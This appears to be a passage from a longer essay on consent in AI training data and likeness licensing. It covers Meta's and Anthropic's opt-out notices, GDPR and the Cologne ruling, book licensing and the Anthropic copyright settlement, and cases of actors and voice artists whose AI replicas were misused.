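Existing users saw the change in a pop-up window. An article carried by techyes describes a large heading, "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", and a big black "Accept" button. Smaller print below the button asked users to allow the company to train on their chats and coding sessions, next to a switch already set to "On". Anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading further had agreed to training.

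Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. Users who ignored the pop-up lost access to the product and gave Anthropic no new chats, whereas Meta's scheme used the posts of Facebook users who ignored every message. The weakness of Anthropic's design was that the switch was preset to allow training, so people who clicked through in a hurry were counted as consenting.

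The change covered new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Agreeing also extended the time Anthropic could keep the data from 30 days to five years. Business and education accounts were exempt, but a student with her own subscription still had a setting to switch off.

Users can change the setting later, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that their data stays in models already trained and in training already under way. Even when users refuse training, Anthropic may use chats that its safety systems flag, for purposes such as detecting harmful content. It may also train on feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. If a woman who has switched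 training off clicks thumbs-down on a poor answer about her symptoms, Anthropic may train on everything she told Claude about them in that chat, though she may well think she has only rated the answer. "Incognito" chats are not used for training even when the setting is on.

ConductAtlas, which compares versions of company policies, shows that the policy in force since July 2026 keeps both the opt-out and these exceptions.

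### Why Meta did not ask for consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent strictly. Pistilli and Trevelin quote its requirement of "a clear affirmative act" that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

Consent isn't freely given if the person has no real choice. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its dominance by making people accept tracking across other websites and apps to use the network. "Specific" means that a company with several purposes needs consent for each of them, and "informed" means that the person knows who will use her data and why. Consent is unambiguous only if she does something to express it, and the regulation excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. She must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it.

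Neither notice would pass this test, because Meta's users did not have to do anything, and a switch preset to "On" works like a box ticked in advance.

The GDPR also allows companies to use personal data on grounds other than consent. To rely on one of these, "legitimate interests", a company must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. People can object, but they must ordinarily give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. Meta relied on this ground, as it had said it would in an earlier announcement, *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*. It accepted objections without reasons, which is more than the law requires. Anthropic's policy also lists legitimate interests as a basis for training, alongside consent when a user submits feedback.

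Meta argued publicly that a model built for Europeans needs their dialects, local knowledge and humour. It also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European users' data, which shows that the practice was common but not that it was right. An opt-in system would have given Meta only the posts of people who bothered to opt in, probably a small and unusual group. Meta would also have had to honour withdrawals, which is hard once a model has learned from the data.

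### The Cologne ruling and the law since

On 12 May 2025 the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training before it began. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the organisation argued that Meta had not shown a legitimate interest. It also invoked the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services.

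In a letter to Meta, the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) objected that some people had no way to keep their data out of AI training, and that Meta had not published clear information on how it had weighed its commercial interests against users' rights. The council also thought the notices might mislead consumers. noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and threatened to sue.

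The court ruled for Meta on 23 May. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes Meta's interest as an economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, the judges thought that nothing less intrusive would work as well, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. They gave weight to Meta's having told users of its plans the year before and to users' ability to object. According to Digital Policy Alert, they also found that Meta was not combining a single user's data from different services.

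Lawyers disagree about how good the court's reasoning is. Freshfields (2025) calls it convincing. A commentary on Mondaq is more doubtful, pointing out that the court let Meta's interest prevail even though public posts can include data about children and sensitive data such as health information. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and doesn't bind other courts, and the parties can still bring a full case.

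The point about advance warning is weaker for old posts. A person who wrote publicly about her divorce in 2012 could not have known about an announcement made in 2024. heise reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner also considered the training lawful for data that users published after mid-2024, when they could have known of the plan. That is a sensible cutoff, but Meta's training included much older posts.

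EU law is moving in the companies' favour. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would state in the GDPR that developing and operating AI can count as a legitimate interest, subject to the same balancing of interests, and would give people an unconditional right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026), whose full headline calls the plan "digital expropriation", reports that the member states have approved the change, but it also needs the European Parliament's approval to become law. Companies still need consent for other things. In November 2026, Euronews' *Italy fines Meta €805m for accessing Facebook Android photos* reported a penalty for accessing photos and videos without consent.

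India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires notice and consent unless the use is on a list of "legitimate uses" (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). The list has no general exception for a company's own interests, so an Indian chatbot company could not rely on Meta's legal argument. But the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. It would not cover most of the posts at issue in Cologne, and the people who wrote them would have no right under the Act to object.

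### Whether silence means agreement

The Cologne court held that Meta did not need users' consent, and did not find that they had given it. Some people would say they had, because they were told and could have objected, and silence does express agreement in some settings.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons describes a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so they have all agreed. Simmons thinks silence counts as agreement only if the members know they are being asked, have a reasonable time to answer, and can object reasonably easily and without too much harm to themselves.

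Meta met most of these conditions fairly well. People had several weeks to object, the form was short, and those who objected could keep using Facebook and even Meta AI. The first condition is doubtful because some users may not have known that their consent was being sought. Silence is not consent from someone who is unaware of the request, just as a board member who is visibly asleep does not agree to a Tuesday meeting by failing to object.

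There is good evidence that people do not read what companies send them. For *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read properly. The terms included clauses that would pass users' data to their employers and the US National Security Agency, and take their first-born child as payment. The researchers report that 98% of participants missed these clauses. Students trying out a new website may be especially careless, and a short email about one change is easier to read than full terms. Still, a company cannot infer much from a lack of objections when people read so little.

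Defaults strongly influence even people who notice they have a choice. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect, although results varied widely between studies. The effect was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation, or felt they already had the option and would be giving it up by switching. A switch that Anthropic set to "On", beside a message about making Claude safer, could easily look like a recommendation.

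These findings are also a reason not to read too much into silence under opt-in. Many people who never click "yes" would not mind if a model learned from their restaurant reviews, so it is better to ask people than to infer their views from silence. In 2025 noyb paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI. noyb was campaigning against the plan, and a person can permit something she doesn't want. Even if the true share who would permit it were several times higher, most of those who stayed silent would not have agreed.

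Anthropic already required every user to choose, so it could have shown two equally prominent buttons with neither selected in advance. Users' choices would then have been reasonable evidence of what they were willing to allow.

If silence is not consent, then Meta's moral defence, like its legal one, has to be that it didn't need consent. This defence has some merit. Nobody thinks a commenter is wronged when someone learns a phrase from their public comment and uses it at work, and a model that picks up Bavarian slang from thousands of strangers does something similar. The defence is much weaker where a post is old, personal or about somebody else, because the people concerned never expected a company to copy it to train a model, and the model may reproduce details about them. It does not cover chatbot conversations, because these were never public.

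### Outputs that nobody can foresee

Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone can give specific consent to training a generative model, even when the buttons are clear. Ordinarily, a person who consents agrees to a particular use and has a fair idea of what will follow. But a generative model can produce an unlimited number of outputs that its developers cannot predict, so nobody can tell her what her data will help create. On this view, her consent cannot be specific, because the uses are open-ended, and a longer notice could not make it informed, because nobody has the relevant information.

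Pistilli and Trevelin add that the link between a person's original consent and what happens later keeps weakening, because developers retrain and adapt models, and one model's outputs can become training data for the next. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing now reduces a person's control later. For example, someone who lets a company learn from her financial history may help build the system that refuses her a loan.

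The best reply is that people often give valid consent to things they cannot foresee. A man who lends a friend his flat doesn't know who will visit or what they will break. A woman who gives her sister power of attorney over her finances cannot list the decisions her sister will make. Biobank donors who give broad consent don't know what scientists will study in ten years. But these people understand the kind of risk they are taking and its limits. The friend may not sublet the flat, the sister must act in the woman's interests, and the biobank's committee can reject a project. Consent therefore has to be specific about the limits, but it doesn't have to cover everything that happens within them.

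This reply seems right, and it narrows Pistilli and Trevelin's conclusion. Their argument is persuasive against a request as vague as "to improve our services", but less so against a company that promises to train only a speech-recognition model, never to imitate an individual speaker, and to delete the recordings after two years. That company can't predict each output either, but a contributor can understand what she is risking.

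The two notices set few limits of this kind. Meta asked to use public posts "to develop and improve generative AI models", and it makes many of those models available to outside developers, so users could not know who would use the models or for what. Anthropic was clearer about the data. It listed the accounts affected, set the retention period and promised not to sell users' data, but it said little about what future models might do.

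Someone also has to enforce limits on how data is used. In Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), Pistilli proposes data fiduciaries, intermediaries with a legal duty to act in people's interests when managing their data. A fiduciary could enforce those limits for chatbot users, as a committee does for biobank donors.

### When Character.AI changed hands

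When people share data, one limit they rely on is who will receive it. Users of Character.AI talked to AI companions, sometimes about things they had told nobody else. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used the service. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. When Character.AI announced the result, it said that the service would keep running and that users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

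Companies often reserve the right to transfer personal data in a merger or bankruptcy. Anthropic's policy does so, according to ConductAtlas's comparison. Such a clause can make a transfer lawful, but a user who signed up to talk to an AI companion is unlikely to have read it, and less likely to have considered that a stranger could buy their chats.

Permission can carry over to a company's buyer. When a doctor retires and sells her practice, the patients' records usually go to her successor, and few patients feel wronged, because the successor needs the records to treat them and owes them the same confidentiality. A buyer who keeps Character.AI running on the same terms is in a similar position with people who still use it. They gave their chats to a service, which still needs those chats to keep track of the conversation.

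Training a different product on the chats would be a new use, and the buyer should ask the users first. An opt-out notice would be an especially poor way to ask. Many of these users will have stopped using the app, and some will have changed their email address, so the buyer couldn't infer from their silence whether they agree.

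## Authors whose books are licensed for training

Book authors have more bargaining power than people who post on Facebook, because they usually own the copyright or have a contract with the publisher that owns it. AI companies have acquired their work in three ways. One company, working through the publisher HarperCollins, asked authors first and paid them. Others bought access from academic publishers that hadn't asked their authors. Anthropic downloaded pirated copies and paid afterwards under a court-supervised settlement.

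### The HarperCollins offer

In late 2024 the writer Daniel Kibblesmith published an offer he had received for his 2017 children's book *Santa's Husband*. BGR's *HarperCollins Asks Authors To License Their Books To Train AI Models* reports that he would get a non-negotiable $2,500 for a three-year licence to train an AI model on the book. He called the offer "abominable", according to The Bookseller.

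HarperCollins asked thousands of authors to license their books for AI training. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the AI company would pay $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher, and the author's half would not count against her advance. The company also had to prevent its model from reproducing more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book, and could not use piracy sites. Publishers Weekly (2024) reports that authors agreed through a one-off contract addendum, which gave HarperCollins no general right to license their work for AI. If an author didn't reply, her book was not included. There seems to be no public count of how many authors agreed.

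HarperCollins's offer was close to a model request. Refusing cost an author $2,500 and nothing else, and a fixed price is no more coercive here than in a shop. The main gap was that HarperCollins did not announce who the buyer was. Publishers Lunch (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that it was Microsoft, which wanted the books for an unannounced model and did not plan to generate new books without human authors. The name could matter a great deal, because some authors would sell to one technology company and never to another. Still, an author who signs knowing that the buyer is secret has accepted that risk, unlike Dougherty's prostate patient, who had no idea that his doctor was leaving anything out.

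The three-year term is easier to misunderstand. A trained model keeps what it has learned, so the end of the term only stops the company from training new models on the book. One question on the addendum would have shown whether an author expected her book to be removed from the model after three years.

### Books that publishers licensed without asking

Academic publishers made licensing deals earlier and on a larger scale. According to Publishers Weekly (2024), Taylor & Francis and Wiley both signed multimillion-dollar agreements with AI firms. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced in May 2024 that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of about $10 million. That fee covers a large catalogue, so an author can't work out from it what her own book earned. Taylor & Francis relied on its existing contracts and didn't ask its authors for permission.

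The publishers have a reasonable case. Academic authors often assign their copyright, or grant an exclusive right to reproduce the work in every form. Training a model involves copying the text, and the publisher owns the right to license copies. Publishers used similar clauses to put old monographs into online databases that their authors had never imagined, and few authors complained about the extra readers. A large catalogue also has many contributors, some of whom have retired, moved or died. A publisher could hardly run a database if it needed a new signature from each of them for every new use.

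The Authors Guild replies that ordinary trade contracts, like those HarperCollins uses, allow publication as a book or in excerpts and reserve all other rights, including AI training, to the author. The guild praises HarperCollins, Cambridge University Press and McFarland for recognising this, but thinks half the fee is far too much for the publisher, which should get roughly an agent's commission plus its costs.

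Whether a contract from before generative AI can cover training depends partly on its wording. A contract that lists formats does not cover training. One that transfers all rights probably does legally, but it is less clear that the author consented.

Suppose a historian assigned the copyright in her monograph in 2004. She was paid very little, and signed because she wanted colleagues to read the book and cite it. She could not have foreseen every database or course pack, but each of them brings readers to her work. A model that learns her argument and repeats it to a student without naming her does not. She accepted uses she could not foresee, but she and her publisher both assumed they would be forms of publishing. The Havasupai donors also signed broad wording that they understood more narrowly.

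The publisher can answer that the historian sold her property, and that someone who sells a car has no say in where the buyer drives it. That seems right for someone who wrote encyclopaedia entries for a flat fee and expected nothing further. The comparison fits the historian badly, because she still earns royalties and relies on the publisher to promote the book. Her contract may make the training lawful, but it is poor evidence that she agreed to the training.

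### The Anthropic settlement

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries and kept them, which he ruled was not fair use on the evidence before him. The parties settled before trial for $1.5 billion.

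If other courts follow the ruling, an AI company that an author turns down could still train on her book by buying a copy and scanning it. Her refusal would control only whether her publisher supplies the file.

The Anthropic copyright settlement covers 482,460 works whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns writers about bad deals, cites a calculation of $3,127 for each claimed work after fees. For most books, the author and publisher split the money evenly by default, but an author whose rights have reverted to her can take it all. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and would receive about $21 million at $1,500 each. Many authors resented sharing the money. According to the settlement website in November 2026, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out that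 month.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, anyone who owned part of the rights to a book could refuse the settlement. To do so, they had to supply each book's registration number and ISBN, describe their interest in it, name any other owners and certify everything under penalty of perjury. Meta's objection form, by contrast, asked for an email address. One owner's refusal removed the book for every owner, so an author or publisher could overrule the other, whereas Taylor & Francis's authors could not overrule their publisher.

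According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, or less than 0.4% of the list. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026. The court called this response "overwhelmingly favorable", but the 91.3% is a share of books, and a book counts as claimed if its publisher files a claim, even if its author never heard of the settlement.

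That author may at least be paid, because the administrator pays co-owners identified in a claim. By April, nobody had filed a claim or opted out for about 40,000 works. Their owners lose the right to sue over what Anthropic did and receive nothing, whether or not the notice reached them.

The court made exceptions for people who had not had a fair chance to refuse. Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, said she learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline, could not understand the notice, and then had a stroke. The court let her and her nephew, who is also her co-author, opt out late. It refused Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, because the administrator had mailed him three notices. The distinction is sensible and resembles Simmons's conditions for treating silence as agreement, but the court could apply it only to people who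 eventually came forward.

People can also say no without understanding what they are doing. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (17 July 2026) reports that a law firm called ClaimsHero recruited authors with the prospect of up to $150,000 per book, without making clear that signing up authorised the firm to opt them out. Writer Beware's *Predatory Opt-Outs* (2025) points out that the promised lawsuit might never have existed. ClaimsHero had to change its advertising after the court intervened.

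### What the judges questioned

Alsup refused to approve the deal when he first saw it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2025) reports that he feared lawyers would force it "down the throat of authors" and complained that the lawyers had not finished the list of works or worked out how to notify people. He told them to design a claim form on which every owner of a book would have to opt in. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, said the court seemed to envisage an unworkable process that would set authors and publishers against each other for years.

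The Daily Journal reported that at the next hearing Alsup asked what would happen if a publisher of 400 books opted out, and when someone might make a "side payment". Any one owner could remove a book on behalf of all its owners, so a publisher might have withdrawn its titles and charged the authors to put them back. *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the changes that followed. The notice banned such deals and set out in full the claims that people would give up. The administrator had to alert the other known owners whenever somebody claimed or withdrew a book, and any owner could argue for a different split. Alsup did not get his requirement that every owner opt in, because a claim from one owner was still enough to include a book.

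Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026 and overruled every objection. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that objectors had only a couple of minutes each at the hearing, though she answered them at more length in her written order. Some wanted Anthropic to delete its models or credit its sources, and she wrote that such requests go beyond what the settlement could provide. Three authors and their lawyers had represented the whole class, and Jackson's *Anthropic and Authors Settle Landmark AI Copyright Case* reports the objection that three people could not speak for all rightsholders, whose views on AI training vary widely. Class members could opt out of the settlement but had little power to change its terms.

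### Whether payment afterwards is consent

An author who filed a claim consented to drop her legal complaint against Anthropic. She could read what the company had done and compare about $3,000 with the chance of winning more in court. But accepting the money did not mean she had permitted what Anthropic did, just as a man who accepts money to repair his fence after a driver crashes through it has not permitted the crash.

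The settlement's terms fit this reading. Owners give up claims about Anthropic's copying and use of the listed works up to 25 August 2025, including any use in training. They keep their claims about anything Anthropic did later and about what its models produce. The notice states that the release is not a licence to train on any copyrighted work. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, except where it has a legal duty to preserve evidence, and it represented that none of them were in the training data of its commercial models. Alsup contrasted the deal with the Google Books settlement, which another court rejected in 2011 for releasing future claims. That release would have treated an author's silence as permission for future use.

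An author who would have accepted $1,500 beforehand but is paid only afterwards loses the chance to set conditions, such as the output limits in the HarperCollins deal. An author who would have refused at any price gets the same cheque. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect what someone owns. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must get the owner's consent, while under a liability rule, they can take it without consent and pay a price that somebody else sets. A liability rule makes sense when asking is impossible, as when a hiker caught in a storm breaks into an empty cabin, but Anthropic could have bought the books, and did buy many others.

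Low settlements for using books without permission can also remove a company's reason to ask for it. The settlement cost Anthropic about $3,100 for each listed book, while Microsoft reportedly offered $5,000 for three years of use. The payments covered different things, and Anthropic risked far more at trial, where damages could have reached $150,000 per work. But a company that expected every such case to settle for a similar amount would have little financial reason to ask authors first.

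### Asking at scale

The Anthropic case also provides evidence on whether publishers could realistically ask authors for consent. The administrator sent notices to people connected with the books, using lists from more than 170 publishers, and for 99.5% of the books at least one notice did not bounce. It expects all its work, including handling claims, to cost about $15 million, or roughly $31 per book. A publisher could afford that for a $5,000 licence, but not for a journal article that earns a few dollars. Reaching one owner per book is also easier than reaching every contributor. The practical objection to asking is therefore strong for articles and edited volumes, but weak for monographs by living authors who already receive royalties from the publisher.

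Collective licensing could cover much of the rest. A society that represents many authors and publishers sells one licence for all their works and shares out the fees. In April 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was working with the societies that pay authors and publishers to develop such a licence for training generative AI. The agency already licenses schools and businesses to copy published material.

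Whether a scheme like this rests on consent depends on how an author's work gets into it. If the society asks her, she answers once instead of once for every AI company. If it includes her unless she objects, it has the weaknesses of Meta's notice. A society could also claim that she joined years ago by letting it collect her photocopying fees, which would repeat the academic publishers' argument about old contracts. Publishers Weekly reports a survey in which many British authors were open to AI training if they gave permission and received fair pay and credit. An opt-in scheme could easily meet the first condition, though an author who would license her textbook but not her poems, or who objects to one particular company, needs a form with more options than a single yes to every buyer.

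## People who sell an AI version of themselves

Unlike an author who licenses a book to an AI company, an actor who sells a persona licence has to appear in what the model produces, often in front of strangers and saying words he has never read. Many of these actors negotiate alone over a contract that the company wrote.

AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025) describes how companies make a stock avatar, a digital replica that any customer can use. An actor spends half a day in front of a green screen, reading from a teleprompter and showing different emotions. Customers then choose his face from a catalogue, pick a language and a tone, and type a script. He receives up to a few thousand euros, depending on how long the licence runs and how well known he is.

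### Synthesia's actors in political propaganda

Synthesia, a London company, sells avatars mainly to businesses for staff training and internal announcements. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported that Venezuelan state television had broadcast videos made with Synthesia's software, in which an avatar read the news on a fictitious channel. The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* describes similar presenters promoting the Chinese Communist Party. Researchers at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, at first took the presenters for paid actors.

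In 2024, the Guardian interviewed several people whose likenesses were used for AI avatars, and most later accounts draw on those interviews. Connor Yeates was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for 4,600 euros. "I don't have rich parents and needed the money," he said. According to AFP, he later discovered that his avatar had promoted Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* recounts that Mark Torres, whose avatar also promoted military rule, feared that people would think he was involved.

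Dan Dewhirst was more careful than most sellers. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?*, which draws on The Guardian and Deadline, says he signed with Synthesia in 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most acting work and he had bills to pay. He worried about the contract's scope and contacted his agent, his union and lawyers. The company assured him that nobody would use his avatar for illegal or unsavoury purposes. Two years later he saw it posing as a news anchor and claiming that Venezuela was thriving.

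Far Out's account leaves unclear whether Dewhirst received this assurance before or after he signed. If he received it before, he agreed partly because of it, and the propaganda falls outside what he agreed to. If he received it afterwards, his consent may have been as broad as the written contract, but Synthesia still broke its promise to him.

Dewhirst remembered wondering, as he read the contract, what anyone would want an avatar to say that they couldn't get a real person to say. An actor on a set sees the script and can walk out, but once he has licensed an avatar, he depends on the company to refuse scripts for him.

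Synthesia told The Guardian that it explains its terms, technology and safeguards to actors at the start. Alexandru Voica, its head of corporate affairs, told AFP that the company's moderators had missed a few videos, partly because of a gap in how it enforced its rules on polarising content and propaganda. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* reports that in October 2024 the company limited political content to enterprise customers with a custom avatar, so stock avatars of actors like Dewhirst could no longer be used for it.

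Voica (2025) sets out Synthesia's more recent terms in *Synthesia launches talent experience program*. Actors receive a flat fee for three years. Customers may not use stock avatars in paid social media advertising, and need a separate release for broadcast. Actors can opt out at any time, and Synthesia then deletes the avatar from its platform. This protects them from new videos but doesn't remove clips already in circulation. Voica mentions no right to approve individual scripts.

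### Contracts that sellers regretted

Adam Coy, a 29-year-old actor and director in New York, licensed his face and voice to a company called MCM in October 2024. AFP reports that he received $1,000 for one year. The contract ruled out pornography, alcohol and tobacco, and apparently little else. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and announced disasters, but MCM had not broken the contract.

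Coy had some protection, since he could expect the licence to end. But a list of forbidden uses only works if the seller can think of everything he would hate. Most people would think to rule out pornography, but hardly anyone would think to rule out being shown as a time traveller predicting catastrophe. A list of permitted uses, such as "product demonstrations and staff training", would have protected him without requiring him to predict the bad ones.

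Coy also said he had initially thought he would appear as an animated avatar. That casts more doubt on his consent than the low fee does, because a cartoon predicting disaster would not have reminded his partner's mother of him. If MCM gave him that impression, or noticed it and said nothing, it could not fairly rely on his signature. But if the contract plainly described a realistic copy and he skimmed it, his complaint is much weaker.

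Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his avatar appearing as a surgeon and a gynaecologist on TikTok and Instagram. It recommended lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. Lee told AFP that he wouldn't have minded a nice advertisement, but that this was obviously a scam. He said his contract prevented him from getting the videos removed. AFP does not give his fee or the length of his licence.

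Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, told AFP that her clients had not fully understood what they were agreeing to. She often sees contracts that grant worldwide, unlimited and irrevocable rights. People who consult a lawyer are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, so her clients may not be typical.

### Faces for Chinese microdramas

Microdramas are series with very short episodes that people watch on their phones. According to the Lowy Institute's *Losing face*, more than 95% of those released in China in the first three months of 2026 reportedly used AI somewhere in their production. The institute cites Rest of World's reporting that people receive $15 to $700 for licensing their faces to microdramas and advertisements.

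ActID, a platform in Shenzhen, lets people license their faces to producers of AI series. *Kínában már bárki bérbe adhatja az arcát AI-sorozatokhoz*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported in July 2026 that about 800 people had registered and about 300 had licensed their faces. ActID had placed roughly ten of those faces in two series. Producers paid 99 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) per episode for each face.

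*Rent your face for AI dramas* (Li, 2026) describes how such platforms usually work. People upload photographs, verify their identity and sign an authorisation that specifies how producers can use their likeness. They can set their price and choose the types of content they will appear in. In theory, this gives them more control than Coy had. Xiao Lin, a 25-year-old, considered signing up but decided against it because of security concerns.

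Sellers who deal directly with a producer may get less. Tang (2026), in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*, reports that a casting director offered Dai Zongqi 500 yuan to use her face in AI dramas for a year. ActID's best-paid sellers received the same amount for one episode. Dai worked out that the offer came to 42 yuan a month and posted online that she was bewildered.

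In The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*, Long Lyu, operations lead at a platform, argues that drama production and advertising budgets have shrunk and that licensing at least gives people a way to earn. Producers also use people's faces without asking. ByteDance, which owns the microdrama app Hongguo, says it has removed more than 85,000 videos with unauthorised AI copies of faces and voices since early 2026.

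A paid licence is better than theft, but that is a low standard for judging the price, because Dai already had a right that nobody use her face without permission. The promised income may also never arrive. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) reports that companies promise high earnings in a short time, while users describe few real gains. A seller who signs mainly because of a false promise about earnings has been deceived, even if every clause on the use of her face is accurate.

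### What Lovo told two voice actors

Coy knew he was selling some kind of avatar, but Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, say they had no idea they were selling a copy of their voices. In 2024 they sued Lovo, which sells AI voices. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025) summarises their account, which the judge had to presume true when deciding which claims could proceed.

Both actors found the work through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" contacted Sage. She alleges that this was Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee. The user told her the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would only be used internally. She asked for confirmation that they would not be broadcast, and the user repeated the assurance. Lovo paid her $400.

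In May 2020 another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman for $1,200 to record for "research purposes only". Before he delivered the recordings, Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the client would not use the scripts for anything else.

The actors later heard a podcast whose AI narrator sounded just like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices to subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and may have been used in thousands of projects. Lovo told the actors' lawyers that its use of the voices was "fully permissioned", that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices. The actors dispute that Lovo removed them.

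In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let several claims proceed:

- The actors can sue for breach of contract over the promises in the Fiverr messages.
- They can sue under New York's civil rights law, which restricts the commercial use of a person's voice without written consent.
- They can sue under the state's consumer protection law, because Lovo allegedly promised its subscribers commercial rights that it could not give them.
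- Sage can pursue a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her original recording.

He dismissed the trademark claims, as well as the copyright claims over the clones themselves, since copyright protects a particular recording and not the voice itself. He also dismissed the claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright, but let the actors try again. They did, and Lovo argues in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (November 2025) that the new version is still "conclusory" and "speculative".

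The actors say that Lovo lied to them, but Oetken also rejected their fraud claim, for two reasons that don't imply Lovo told the truth. First, New York compensates fraud victims for what they lost, not for what they could have earned, and Lovo had paid both actors the agreed fee. Second, a false promise about something the contract itself covers counts as a breach of contract, not as a separate fraud.

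If the allegations are true, neither actor consented to a clone. Lehrman permitted research, not the sale of his voice to subscribers. Whether his consent to the research was valid depends on what Lovo intended. If Lovo wanted the recordings for research and only later decided to sell a clone, it had valid permission and exceeded it. If it planned to sell a clone all along, it got the recordings by lying. Sage's account suggests the latter, since she alleges that Lovo played her real and cloned voices to investors in spring 2020, only months after hiring her.

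Lovo also relies on Fiverr's standard terms of service, which Oetken called the only plausible basis for Lovo's right to use the recordings as it did. Even if those terms gave buyers broad rights, they would be poor evidence that Lehrman agreed to a clone. Neither he nor the buyer mentioned them, and when he asked about this kind of reuse, the buyer ruled it out in writing.

Coy's and Lehrman's cases call for different safeguards. A clear summary, a sample video or a question about what the avatar might say could have helped Coy. Lehrman had already asked the right questions. Better disclosure rules do little against someone willing to lie, so he needed a written promise and a court that would enforce it.

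### Athletes who set their own rules

Famous people can often make companies accept their conditions. Blake (2026), in *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights*, describes an agreement between the Australian footballer Cristian Volpato and Callandor, a Los Angeles company that runs a registry of permissions. Volpato registered his likeness, voice, movement patterns and performance data, together with the uses he allows. A brand checks its proposed campaign against those permissions and, if the campaign fits, can go ahead without negotiating a new contract.

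Blake calls the campaigns "athlete-approved", but Volpato seems to give much of that approval in advance, when he sets his permissions. He gives up some of the control he would have if an agent judged each deal separately. Blake doesn't report the fee, how long the agreement lasts or how Volpato can leave it. For someone who wants to review every script, a registry is enough only if it also requires their approval before each campaign.

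Volpato's real advantage is that brands want him in particular, so it doesn't follow that every actor needs a registry. The Chinese platforms already let sellers set their price and choose their content, but a producer who dislikes one ActID seller's conditions has about 300 other faces to choose from. A seller who refuses horror, romance and advertising may keep full control of their face but get no work. Unions can give ordinary performers more leverage by negotiating for all of them at once, and California restricts some vague replica contracts whatever the seller's bargaining power.

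### When a parent signs

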